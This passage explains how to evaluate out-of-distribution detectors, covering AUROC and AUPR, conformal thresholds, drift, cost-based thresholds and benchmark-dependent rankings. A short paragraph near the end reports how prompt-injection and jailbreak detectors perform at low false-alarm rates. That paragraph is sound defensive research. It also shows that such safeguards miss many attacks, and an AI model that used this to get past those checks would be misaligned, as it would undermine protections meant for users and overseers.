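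The higher swap adds more to the AUPR wherever precision falls steadily down the list, as it does for most useful detectors. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that the higher swap always adds more, which is slightly too strong. If a list starts with ten familiar inputs, then 20 novel ones, then one familiar and one novel, the lower swap adds more to the average precision.

The choice between AUROC and AUPR therefore depends on which mistakes matter, not on rarity alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when their eventual use is unknown, and also when misses are especially serious, because avoiding misses requires a low threshold. They recommend AUPR when false alarms do much more harm than misses and only the top of the list matters, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests, but they warn against it even then if a model must serve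 several groups fairly. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another. Repeatedly choosing the change that most increased the AUPR favoured the first group, and in one version made the ranking within the second group worse.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the general claim. Of these, 144 supported it by citing Davis and Goadrich, who had argued for the precision-recall *curve* but never said that the *area* under it was the better measure.

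Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend the ROC curve in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, calling the case against it a misinterpretation of how ROC and precision-recall curves differ. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", and argues that AUPR is lower because it measures something different. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, had already raised a different objection to AUPR, showing that it can favour models with a lower expected F<sub>1</sub> score, a standard average of precision and detection rate. They proposed rescaling both axes of the precision-recall curve.

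Researchers still differ in which measures they use. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects its models by average precision because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. It also reports AUROC and cautions against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalence. Hermary and colleagues find no consensus on a replacement for the standard measures in anomaly detection.

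AUROC is useful for ranking out-of-distribution detectors on a benchmark because it does not depend on how many novel inputs the tester included. AUPR gives more weight to strict thresholds, which users often want, but how much more depends on the benchmark's mix of novel and familiar inputs.

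## How to choose a threshold and report the errors at it

AUROC and AUPR summarize a detector's performance over many thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. A tester can set it to keep false alarms within a limit, to minimize the total harm from errors, or to work well on a sample of novel inputs. The first method requires only familiar inputs. The other two also require novel inputs, which may not resemble those the detector will receive in use.

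### Setting an alarm budget

Suppose a user can tolerate false alarms on a share α of familiar inputs. The tester collects *n* familiar inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and sorts their anomaly scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in place

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 calibration scores and α = 5%, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score.

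This method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states the guarantee that the probability of flagging a new familiar input is at most α. If the new score and the 1,000 calibration scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The detector flags the input only if its score is in the top 50 places, so the probability is 50/1,001, or 4.995%. Ties can only lower this probability. The guarantee holds for scores of any distribution and for any detector, even one that can't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

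The formula also gives the minimum size of the calibration set. At α = 5%, the minimum is 19 scores. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, so no score can serve as the threshold and the detector must not flag any input. At α = 0.1%, the minimum is 999 scores.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a tester might have collected. A particular set may contain unusually few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the scores have a continuous distribution, the false alarm rate from one calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. With *n* = 1,000 calibration scores and a target rate of α = 5%, the false alarm rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 5% for nearly half of them.

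Strict budgets are harder to meet accurately. With 1,600 scores and a 1% budget, the false alarm rate exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of calibration sets. With 1,000 scores and a 0.1% budget, it exceeds 0.15% for 22% of them. For *n* scores and a budget of α, the spread of the rate is roughly 1/√(*n*α) as a fraction of the budget. With a 0.1% budget, reducing that fraction to a tenth takes about 100,000 familiar inputs.

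A tester who wants more certainty can raise the threshold. Using the 960th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 951st keeps the false alarm rate below 5% for about 92% of calibration sets, but causes more misses. Bates and colleagues also construct an upper bound on the false alarm rate that holds at every threshold at once, with a confidence level the tester chooses, so the tester can compare several thresholds on one calibration set and still rely on the bound for the one they pick.

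The method has kept close to its budget in experiments. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested it on simulated data with budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%, and measured rates of 0.63–1.10%, 4.93–5.23% and 9.85–10.35%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compared it with other ways of setting thresholds for language-model classifiers. At a 1% budget, the other methods were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while the conformal thresholds stayed within the budget. Even half a percentage point matters for a filter that handles 50,000 legitimate emails a day, because a rate of 1.5% instead of 1% means 750 emails to review instead of 500.

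An alarm budget does not limit misses, so even a random score can meet it.

### When familiar inputs change

Exchangeability fails when the familiar inputs in use differ from those in the calibration set. Barber, Candès and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that this often happens, for instance when data drift over time. Suppose familiar scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the tester sets the threshold for 5% false alarms. If a change in lighting then raises every familiar score by 0.5, the false alarm rate rises to 12.6%. If novel scores also rise by 0.5, the ROC curve stays the same, so measuring AUROC again would not reveal the problem.

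One remedy for drift is to recalibrate. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, set the threshold of their image-quality monitor from clean images and warn that a change of camera may require a new threshold. Barber and colleagues instead weight each calibration score, so that recent data can count for more. This weighting reduces the damage from drift but doesn't remove it.

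A threshold set on training data can give more false alarms than intended on new familiar inputs. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data to allow a 10% false alarm rate, then tested them on held-out familiar data in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. The false alarm rate averaged 19.4%. Setting the thresholds on held-out data instead gave 10.0%.

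Recent inputs used for recalibration may include novel ones. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why such contamination tends to make the threshold too strict. If 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs are novel and have the highest scores, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gives only about 3%, and the detector misses more novel inputs than planned.

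Without labels, a tester cannot always distinguish drift from novel inputs. Balachandran proves this with two situations that produce identical streams. In the first, 5% of inputs are novel, and all of them look just like the most unusual 10% of familiar inputs, so 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.5% of the stream looks unusual. In the second, no inputs are novel, but the familiar ones have drifted until 14.5% of them look unusual in the same way. To keep false alarms within a 10% budget in the second situation, a detector can flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the unusual-looking inputs. Because the streams are identical, it also catches at most 69% of the novel inputs in the first. This is a worst case, and novel inputs that look different from any familiar ones are easier to catch.

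A detector that updates itself from unlabelled inputs can get worse. Balachandran tested detectors that store the most novel-looking inputs as examples of novelty. When novel inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were familiar, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Each familiar input stored by mistake raised the scores of similar familiar inputs, so the detector stored more of them.

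An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between groups of familiar inputs. Suppose half of a camera's familiar images are taken in the daytime and half at night. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for daytime images and 1 for night images. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms overall then flags about 1% of daytime images and 9% of night images. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) studies the same problem among the boxes that an object detector draws, and compares each box only with familiar boxes from its own group.

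### Weighing the two errors

A threshold can also come from the costs of the two errors. Let π be the prevalence of novel inputs, and suppose the tester lowers the threshold slightly. The false alarm rate rises by Δ*F* and the detection rate by Δ*D*. Per input, the extra false alarms cost (1 − π) × Δ*F* × the cost of a false alarm, and the extra detections save π × Δ*D* × the cost of a miss. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, which happens where the slope of the ROC curve is

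$$\frac{\Delta D}{\Delta F}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Take a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 in the model with two equal bell curves, where *d*′ is 2.33. One input in 1,000 is novel, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The slope should then be 999/100 = 9.99. The slope at threshold *z* is exp(*d*′*z* − *d*′²/2) in this model, so the best threshold is

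$$z=\frac{\ln 9.99+d'^2/2}{d'}=2.15$$

At this threshold, the false alarm rate is 1.6% and the miss rate is 43%. A miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but familiar inputs are so much more common than novel ones that the threshold with the least expected harm still misses almost half the novel inputs.

The table compares this threshold with others for 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. Each false alarm adds 1 to the total loss, and each miss adds 100.

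| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% false alarms | 999 | 50 | 6,000 |
| Lowest cost | 1,566 | 43 | 5,900 |
| 5% false alarms | 4,995 | 25 | 7,500 |
| Highest Youden index | 12,200 | 12 | 13,400 |
| 5% misses | 24,800 | 5 | 25,300 |

At a 5% miss rate, one of the two settings used for FPR95, the detector's expected loss is two and a half times that of having no detector.

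The *Youden index* is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and many testers choose the threshold that maximizes it. On a smooth ROC curve, the slope at that threshold is 1. This choice minimizes the expected harm from errors only if the ratio of familiar to novel inputs equals the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm. If 0.1% of inputs are novel, a miss would have to be as harmful as 999 false alarms. The index suits a test where novel and familiar inputs are equally common and both errors are equally serious, but few detectors work in such conditions.

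Paplhám and colleagues describe the alarm budget and the weighted cost as two formulations of the same detection problem. On a smooth curve whose slope falls steadily, each budget corresponds to some ratio of costs. In this example, a 5% budget would give the lowest weighted cost if a miss were as bad as about 326 false alarms. Calculating this ratio can help a user who finds it easier to name a budget than a cost.

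A curve drawn from real scores consists of steps, so the tester can calculate the total cost at every threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The prevalence is a harder problem. If 1% of inputs were novel instead of 0.1%, the best threshold in the example would give about 12% false alarms and 12% misses. The calculation also assumes that novel inputs in use will have the same distribution of scores as those in the test. Small errors in the costs matter less because the total changes little near its minimum. For example, a 1% budget gives a total only about 2% higher than the best threshold does.

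### One threshold for several kinds of novel input

Testers who have some novel inputs can use them to choose the threshold, but they should not use the same inputs to measure the detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested what happens when one threshold has to work for several novel datasets. They used two detectors, ODIN and SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), with networks trained on CIFAR-10. SNGP is designed to preserve the distances between inputs inside the network, so that unusual inputs stay far from familiar ones.

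They set one threshold so that each detector flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. They set a second using CIFAR-100 as validation data, so that the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged equalled the share of CIFAR-100 images missed. They then kept each threshold fixed for three other novel datasets: TinyImageNet, the scene photographs of LSUN, and the house numbers of SVHN. The table shows the miss rates.

| Novel images | ODIN, 5% false alarms | ODIN, CIFAR-100 threshold | SNGP, 5% false alarms | SNGP, CIFAR-100 threshold |
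|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 4.3% | 0.5% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| LSUN | 11.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SVHN | 50.9% | 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

At 5% false alarms, ODIN has fewer misses than SNGP on TinyImageNet but about ten times as many on house numbers.

The CIFAR-100 threshold catches far more novel images because it is much lower. It also flags 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images with ODIN and 16.2% with SNGP, rates that many users could not accept. CIFAR-100 images look so much like CIFAR-10 images that the two error rates are equal only when both are high. Validation images that are easier to tell apart, such as random noise, would tend to give a higher threshold and more misses. The result therefore depends heavily on which novel inputs the tester has.

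Many published results instead fit the threshold to each test set. For ODIN on house numbers, choosing the threshold that makes the two error rates equal lowers the miss rate from 50.9% to 18.5%, but it also flags 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images. The threshold fitted to TinyImageNet flags 4.7% of them. Choosing between these thresholds requires knowing in advance which kind of novel input will arrive. Fitting a threshold to a small test set also exploits chance patterns that will not recur.

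Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give an equal error rate of 4.40% for ODIN on LSUN, which conflicts with the 11.4% in the table. If the detector misses 11.4% at 5% false alarms, the equal error rate must lie between 5% and 11.4%. The bell-curve model predicts 11% misses from the AUROC of 97.9%, which matches the table, so the 4.40% is probably a misprint.

The two meanings of FPR95 also require different thresholds. The miss rate at 5% false alarms uses one threshold for every novel dataset, because only familiar scores determine it. The false alarm rate at 5% misses needs a new threshold for each novel dataset, and the tester has to know the novel scores to set it. The reported figure doesn't show this choice of threshold, and as recently as May 2026, *What Information Matters?* used this second version and described it as "independent of the threshold".

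### Separation and the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also argued that standard measures ignore how far apart the two groups of scores are. They simulated three sets of detectors, nine in total, with the same AUROC within each set. They proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), a measure for which lower values are better.

| Simulated detector | AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms | False alarms at 5% misses | AUTC |
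|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 29.5% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 30.5% | 15.9% | 43.2% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 26.1% | 17.8% | 34.5% |
| 6 | 95.5% | 26.0% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| 7 | 84.7% | 46.5% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 80.1% | 46.3% | 31.9% |
| 9 | 84.7% | 53.7% | 62.6% | 41.0% |

Detectors 1 and 2 both separate the groups perfectly. A wide range of thresholds works with detector 1, but a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors with detector 2. Detector 4 is similarly sensitive to the threshold because nearly all its scores are close to zero. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues would therefore choose detector 1 over 2, and detector 6 over 4.

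To calculate AUTC, the tester plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold as it moves from 0 to 1, then averages the areas under the two curves. The false alarm rate at *t* is the share of familiar scores above *t*, so the area under its curve is simply the average familiar score. In the same way, the area under the miss rate curve is one minus the average novel score. Therefore

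$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1-(\text{mean novel score}-\text{mean familiar score})}{2}$$

AUTC depends only on the distance between the two averages, not on how much the groups overlap. This is why detector 2 in the table has a worse AUTC than detector 8, even though detector 2 makes no errors at the right threshold and detector 8 misses 80.1% of novel inputs at 5% false alarms. In the experiment with real images, SNGP also had a better AUTC than ODIN on TinyImageNet (26.4% against 33.6%) but missed more than three times as many images at 5% false alarms.

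AUTC also changes when the scores are rescaled, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. The ten scores in the earlier worked example have an AUROC of 0.896 and an AUTC of 0.33. Squeezing them into the range from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the AUTC to 0.48. Applying a steep S-shaped function to the original scores, which pushes those of 0.70 and above towards 1 and the others towards 0, lowers it to about 0.21. All three versions rank the inputs identically and have the same ROC curve, so a researcher could improve a detector's AUTC without catching any more novel inputs.

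The concern behind AUTC is still reasonable, because scores shift in use and a wide gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs leaves more room for error. But rescaling the scores to widen that gap also makes the shifts larger. It is more informative to measure how much the false alarm rate changes between batches of familiar inputs from different days or cameras.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note two further limits of AUTC. It weights both kinds of error equally, and it rewards scores near 0 and 1 even when a user would prefer calibrated probabilities. They recommend reporting AUTC alongside the error rates at a fixed threshold, and leave open whether better separation makes detectors more robust.

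### Plots for low false alarm rates

On an ordinary ROC graph, all false alarm rates below 1% fall in the leftmost hundredth of the width. A *logarithmic axis* gives the same width to each factor of ten, so the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the one from 10% to 100%. A rate of zero can't be shown on this axis, so the plot has to start at a small positive rate. With 10,000 familiar inputs, the lowest rate above zero is 0.01%, and the curve there depends on a single input. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a random score gives a curve instead of a straight line, so it helps to draw that curve for comparison.

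A *detection error trade-off* (DET) plot shows the miss rate against the false alarm rate and stretches both axes with the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. In the model with two equal bell curves,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{miss rate})=-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})-d'$$

so each detector becomes a straight line with a slope of −1. Better detectors have lower lines. Detectors with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99, whose ROC curves both crowd into the top left corner, give parallel lines that are easy to tell apart. If the scores are normal but the two groups have different spreads, the line is still straight but has a different slope. A bend means that no rescaling of the scores would make both groups normal.

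A tester who wants a single number can use the *partial area*, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false alarm rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average detection rate over the range. The two imaginary detectors whose curves cross, A and B, both have an AUROC of 0.80, but between 0 and 5% false alarms, the average detection rate is 61% for A, 6.25% for B, and 2.5% for a random score.

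Some software, including the Python library scikit-learn, rescales the partial area so that a random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On that scale A has 0.80 and B has 0.52, so a report should state whether the area was rescaled as well as the range it covers. A partial area up to 0.1% needs many familiar inputs. With 1,000 of them, it would depend on only one familiar score, the highest.

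### Does the largest area also win at strict thresholds?

Recent comparisons suggest that a detector that is clearly best by AUROC is often also best at a fixed threshold, but that the order of the other detectors can change considerably. Wang and Xiao ranked 16 scoring methods over eight tasks by AUROC and FPR95. Their scores are higher for familiar inputs, so their FPR95 is presumably the miss rate at 5% false alarms. CADRef came first on average by both measures, but RMDS was tenth by AUROC and fourth by FPR95, and the maximum softmax probability was thirteenth by AUROC and ninth by FPR95. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the best detector by AUROC also had the lowest false alarm rate at 5% misses for eight of nine kinds of anomaly.

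Becker and colleagues published both versions of FPR95, so readers can see where the order changes. They tested how well various scores detect blur, noise and other damage in photographs. The results below are for damage at the second of five severity levels. The first five scores are general-purpose, and the degradation manifold is Becker and colleagues' own.

| Score | AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms | False alarms at 5% misses |
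|---|---|---|---|
| Activation histograms | 72.6% | 83.3% | 77.9% |
| GRAM | 71.9% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.5% | 76.8% | 86.7% |
| ViM | 68.1% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 73.7% | 87.7% |
| Degradation manifold | 89.7% | 19.7% | 35.2% |

Among the general-purpose scores, activation histograms have the largest area under the curve but miss the most damaged images at 5% false alarms. Mahalanobis distance has the smallest area and misses the fewest. Ranking the scores by false alarms at 5% misses gives almost the same order as ranking them by area, so the larger areas come from the part of the curve where more false alarms are allowed. The degradation manifold leads by enough to rank first on every measure. At the highest severity, activation histograms do better than the other four on all three measures, so the reversal depends on how hard the novel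 inputs are to detect.

Prompt injection detectors show a similar reversal. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested detectors on attacks mixed with harmless prompts that contain suspicious wording. A simple word-frequency model had an AUROC of 0.923 and caught 23% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, had an AUROC of 0.878 but caught 35% at the same false alarm rate. The difference in detection rates is uncertain because DeBERTa's rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across three training runs. The test also contained only 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% false alarm rate meant about three prompts.

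Jailbreaks are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that several jailbreak detectors caught far fewer attacks at low false alarm rates than the bell-curve model predicts from their high AUROCs.

### What to report

The table lists the minimum a reader needs to judge a detector at its threshold. The examples use Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' results for ODIN and assume they used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their false alarm rate of exactly 5.00% suggests that they set the threshold and measured the rate on the same images. A tester should use separate images for the two steps.

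| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Positive class and direction of the score | Novel inputs are positive, and higher scores mean more novel |
| Rule for the threshold, and the data behind it | 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10, with one threshold for all novel datasets |
| False alarm rate, with its uncertainty | 5.0% of 10,000 images (95% interval 4.6% to 5.4%) |
| Miss rate for each novel dataset at that threshold | TinyImageNet 4.3%, LSUN 11.4%, SVHN 50.9% |
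| AUROC for each novel dataset | TinyImageNet 99.1%, LSUN 97.9%, SVHN 89.9% |
| Precision at plausible prevalences | 9% to 16% if 1% of inputs are novel, 1% to 2% if 0.1% are |
| Conditions that call for a new threshold | A new camera, or a false alarm rate outside the expected range |

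## Which test data the curve rests on

An ROC curve shows how well a detector separates in-distribution inputs from one set of novel inputs. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible scoring function depends on that set.

Suppose a detector measures one number *x* on each input. For familiar inputs, *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Novel inputs of type A have a mean of 2 and those of type B a mean of −2, with the same spread. The table gives the AUROC of three possible anomaly scores:

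| Anomaly score | Against A | Against B | Against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| −*x* | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Distance of *x* from 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Each score is the best possible for one of the three columns. A tester with only type A would choose the first score, which does far worse than chance against type B.

Real detectors show the same dependence. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features inside the network lie from those of the training images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists AUROCs for this distance and for the maximum softmax probability, using a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC when the out-of-distribution images are close-ups of textures (89.8% against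 82.4%), but a much lower one when they are general photographs (69.3% against 84.9%) or plants (63.7% against 88.4%).

### Near and far test sets

OpenOOD v1.5 deals with this by testing each detector on several novel datasets in two groups. Near-OOD images resemble the familiar ones and far-OOD images do not. The benchmark has four versions, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Two of them look like this:

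| Familiar images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), Textures, scenes (Places365) |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | Plants (iNaturalist), Textures, OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets for CIFAR-10 by content. They found this impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted those datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD images for ImageNet are therefore harder partly by definition, and a different group might be hard for a new kind of detector.

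Zhang and colleagues left out the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs that Liang and colleagues had used to test ODIN, because resizing had left visible artefacts that made the photographs too easy to detect. For tuning detectors, they also set aside out-of-distribution images from categories that do not appear in the test.

They published results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, and no method won everywhere. These are some of the average AUROCs, for scores applied to a network trained in the standard way:

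| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network before calculating the score, and ASH removes most of the small ones. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The table's ImageNet results come from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and both ASH and ReAct did much worse on vision transformers.

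An average over datasets also depends on how the tester weights them. OpenOOD's near-OOD average counts SSB-hard and NINCO equally. For the maximum softmax probability, that average is 76.0%, and Wang and Xiao list an AUROC of 72.1% on SSB-hard, so the AUROC on NINCO must be about 80%. Pooling the images would weight the datasets by size instead, because each pair used to compute the area contains one novel input. SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879, so the pooled AUROC would be 72.9%.

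Through several generations of detectors, AUROC has remained lower on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compares each image with the names of familiar classes and with unrelated words. With ImageNet as the familiar set, the method's AUROC is 96.7% on Textures but 84.2% on NINCO. With CIFAR-10, it is 100.0% on handwritten digits and 91.8% on CIFAR-100. In November 2026, Wang and Xiao reported large gains from their method on far-OOD images, especially textures, but consistently worse results on SSB-hard. With ResNet-50, its AUROC on SSB-hard was 69.2%, three points below that of the maximum softmax probability.

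For data other than photographs, the tester has to decide what counts as near-OOD and far-OOD. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) built a detector for a program that outlines lung tumours in CT scans. They counted scans of other chest diseases, such as pulmonary embolism, as near-OOD and scans of other parts of the body as far-OOD. The AUROC was above 93% on the near-OOD scans and above 99% on the far-OOD scans.

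Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's detector had learned from as few as 20 examples of novel scans. Such training helps most when the examples resemble the test data. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network to be uncertain on extra images similar to TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. The area under the curve rose by 8.0 points on the near-OOD sets and 3.7 on the far-OOD sets, compared with using the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network. Several methods that used no extra images did better on the far-OOD sets. A result on the kinds of novel input used in training is therefore weak evidence about other kinds, so Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also tested their detector on two kinds of scan it had not learned from, COVID-19 and breast cancer, and found areas above 94%.

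### Blurred and redrawn familiar images

The choice of familiar test images matters as much as the choice of unfamiliar ones. Most benchmarks take familiar test images from the same source as the training images, but a detector in use also receives blurred photographs, drawings and pictures from other cameras. *Full-spectrum detection* adds such images to the familiar group. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 images with 15 kinds of damage at five severities, a set of artistic renderings, and a set of new photographs collected to match the original ones.

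The area under the ROC curve on near-OOD images fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. For the maximum softmax probability, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD ones. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups before classifying, lost the least, going from 72.9% to 66.2% on near-OOD images. The detectors had been responding to any difference from the training photographs, including differences that leave the class unchanged.

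Zhang and colleagues count alarms on these altered images as mistakes, since a blurred dog is still a dog and an alarm would stop the classifier from using what it has learned. But the classifier's own accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the images were added to the test, so many of the alarms would have fallen on images it got wrong. Becker and colleagues, whose monitor looks for blur and noise, counted damaged photographs as the ones to catch, so they would treat an alarm on the same blurred dog as correct. Before drawing the curve, a tester has to decide whether such alarms count as correct or false, based on what the user will do when the alarm goes off.

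### Rankings that reverse with the familiar data

Researchers often pick a detector by its results on ImageNet and then use it elsewhere. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors rank the same on other datasets. They used CLIP without further training, so the familiar classes were defined only by a list of names, and ran seven detectors on 17 datasets of familiar classes. The table shows five of the detectors on six of the datasets. Each figure is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, where a random score would miss 95%.

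| Familiar images | MCM | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 23% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 32% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Infograph (infographics) | 87% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 49% |
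| **Mean of 16 datasets** | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| **Worst of 16 datasets** | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

All seven detectors missed more than 80% of novel images on at least one dataset. NegLabel was the best of the seven on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average, yet on ImageNet it did no better than chance. (The averages leave out a texture dataset whose images also appear among the novel ones.)

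De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two kinds of evidence. CLIP gives each image a similarity to every class name. The *level* is the highest similarity, which measures how strongly the image matches its best class. The *sharpness* is the highest similarity minus the average one, which measures how far the best class stands out from the rest. Three invented images with three class names each show the difference:

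| Image | Similarities | Level | Sharpness | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.356 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.336 |

MaxLogit uses the level alone, so it cannot separate image 1 from image 3. MCM is the maximum softmax probability calculated from the similarities, and it cannot separate image 1 from image 2. Adding a constant γ to every similarity ℓ multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels:

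$$\frac{e^{\ell_c+\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j+\gamma}}=\frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Because CLIP's similarities lie close together, MCM is almost exactly a rescaled version of the sharpness, as De la Jara and colleagues show. Energy, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, is close to the average similarity plus a constant.

The best way to score images depends on which images are familiar. MCM measures how much better an image matches one class name than the others, which works for a typical ImageNet photograph because it matches one of the 1,000 names much better than the rest. A satellite image matches none of its class names much better than the others even when it is familiar, and MCM does no better than chance on EuroSAT. When the familiar classes are bird species, the strength of the best match, which MaxLogit uses, separates familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly.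 When De la Jara and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet classes, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the number grew, so a benchmark's ranking of detectors depends partly on how many class names it uses.

NegLabel uses a third kind of evidence, comparing the image with the familiar names and with dissimilar words from WordNet, a dictionary database. The method is supposed to pick words suited to each dataset, but it picked nearly the same ones for CIFAR-100 and MNIST as for ImageNet. Its miss rate was 13 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 7 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38 points higher on MNIST.

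Some of the highest miss rates may be too high because some test images were wrongly counted as novel. For most of the 17 datasets, the novel images came from one shared pool built for ImageNet, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove images whose class was also on the familiar list. A photograph of a dog could therefore count as novel when the familiar images were infographics that included dogs. Two of the seven detectors, MaxLogit and GL-MCM, had miss rates above 80% only in tests with this shared pool. The reversal also appears without the pool. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which each have their own OpenOOD test sets, NegLabel and the Mahalanobis distance each beat the other by about 50 points on one of the two datasets.

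The best of five detectors also changed in seven of 13 groups of tests when De la Jara and colleagues replaced CLIP with two other vision-language models. Their remedy converts the original score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among familiar images, and raises an alarm if any of the three is unusually low. On five OpenOOD tasks, it reduced the gap between the best and worst of five scores from 29.9 points to 3.3. But they had designed the method on smaller versions of the same tasks, and it made some results worse on the other two models. Their advice to test again whenever the familiar data or the model changes is better supported, because it depends only on the evidence that detector rankings can reverse.

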